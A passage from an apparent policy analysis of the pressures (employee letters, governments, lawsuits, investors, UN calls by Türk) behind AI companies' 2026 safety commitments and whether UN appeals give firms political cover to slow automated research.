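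Pressure from staff seems to have mattered more for the companies' promises. The July letter had 1,134 signatories, and SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that they included people at younger companies such as Thinking Machines. A developer depends on a few researchers whom its competitors would hire, so it has to take their worries seriously. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and Amodei's essay appeared that weekend.

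The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* calls the essay the most immediate reason the debate reached the public. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official whom the think tank interviewed, pointed out that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Competitors who respond that fast have probably been discussing it already. Martin also thought the companies' competing incentives could make an actual slowdown unlikely, and the growth of automated research at Anthropic fits his view.

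Governments gave companies some encouragement to accept outside auditors, but little encouragement to slow their research. The US government restricted some models over the summer, and its September accord gave OpenAI a reason to arrange outside assessments. But Trump also dismissed the warnings and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. China's government rejected talk of an AI threat on the same day that Türk sent his letter.

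Legal pressure was also building, with mixed effects on Türk's demands. Fifteen state attorneys general had already told OpenAI to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face breach when Türk wrote, and California sued the company in November. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company good reasons to tighten its security and document its decisions, but it may also make the company less willing to share lessons from its accidents, for fear that they could be used against it in court.

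Investors are part of the reason the companies did not do more. A company that describes automated research as an advantage in its stock market filing may have to lower its forecasts if it then limits that research.

Together, these pressures explain every change in the table. The UN's calls may have added to them in a way nobody can measure. Even if Türk had never written, OpenAI would almost certainly still have paused in September, and Anthropic would still have invited METR in. The main difference is that there would have been no speeches to the Security Council.

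### Do UN calls give cover to willing companies?

A more favourable view of the UN's calls is that they help companies that already want to slow down. The head of such a company must explain to investors why it is delaying a profitable product, and to staff why a competitor may overtake them. The delay is easier to justify as something the UN has asked of the whole industry than as one executive's private worry. On this view, Türk's letter could matter even though it contained little that was new to developers.

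Some evidence suggests that companies wanted this kind of help. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, spoke to many of the people who signed the employees' letter in July. He told Fortune that they did not want a pause, but that the companies were looking for the option to slow down later with a third party's support. In a policy document already online before Türk's letter, OpenAI complained that frontier developers largely set their own rules. It wanted "democratically accountable standards" and independent verification instead.

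But the third party these companies had in mind was mostly the US government. The employees addressed their letter to it, and OpenAI was writing about a federal framework. Unlike Türk, the US government can pass a law that binds an American company's domestic competitors or lets them coordinate.

For an American developer, the UN's support could be a disadvantage. The United States had voted against renewing Türk's term two months before he wrote. Trump rejected global control of AI and claimed on social media that only China was pleased by the campaign against it. An executive who cited the UN to justify a delay would invite an attack from the president, whose government buys, restricts and investigates the company's products. It was much safer to cite the White House accord, as OpenAI did.

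A company could also use its speech at the Security Council as cover, citing it as evidence of responsibility while changing very little. Brakel had a more concrete worry, that governments would offer developers a shield from liability along with the new oversight. People harmed by an AI agent might then find it harder to get compensation than they do now, which is the opposite of what Türk asked for.

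The argument is stronger for governments that have no frontier developer of their own. A small country that asks OpenAI for access to its test records has little leverage, but a request that Türk and Guterres support is harder to dismiss as one country's complaint. Companies have had this political cover since 14 September, and none is reported to have used it. A board that wanted to delay a dangerous model could already cite the Guiding Principles, which date from 2011, to its shareholders.
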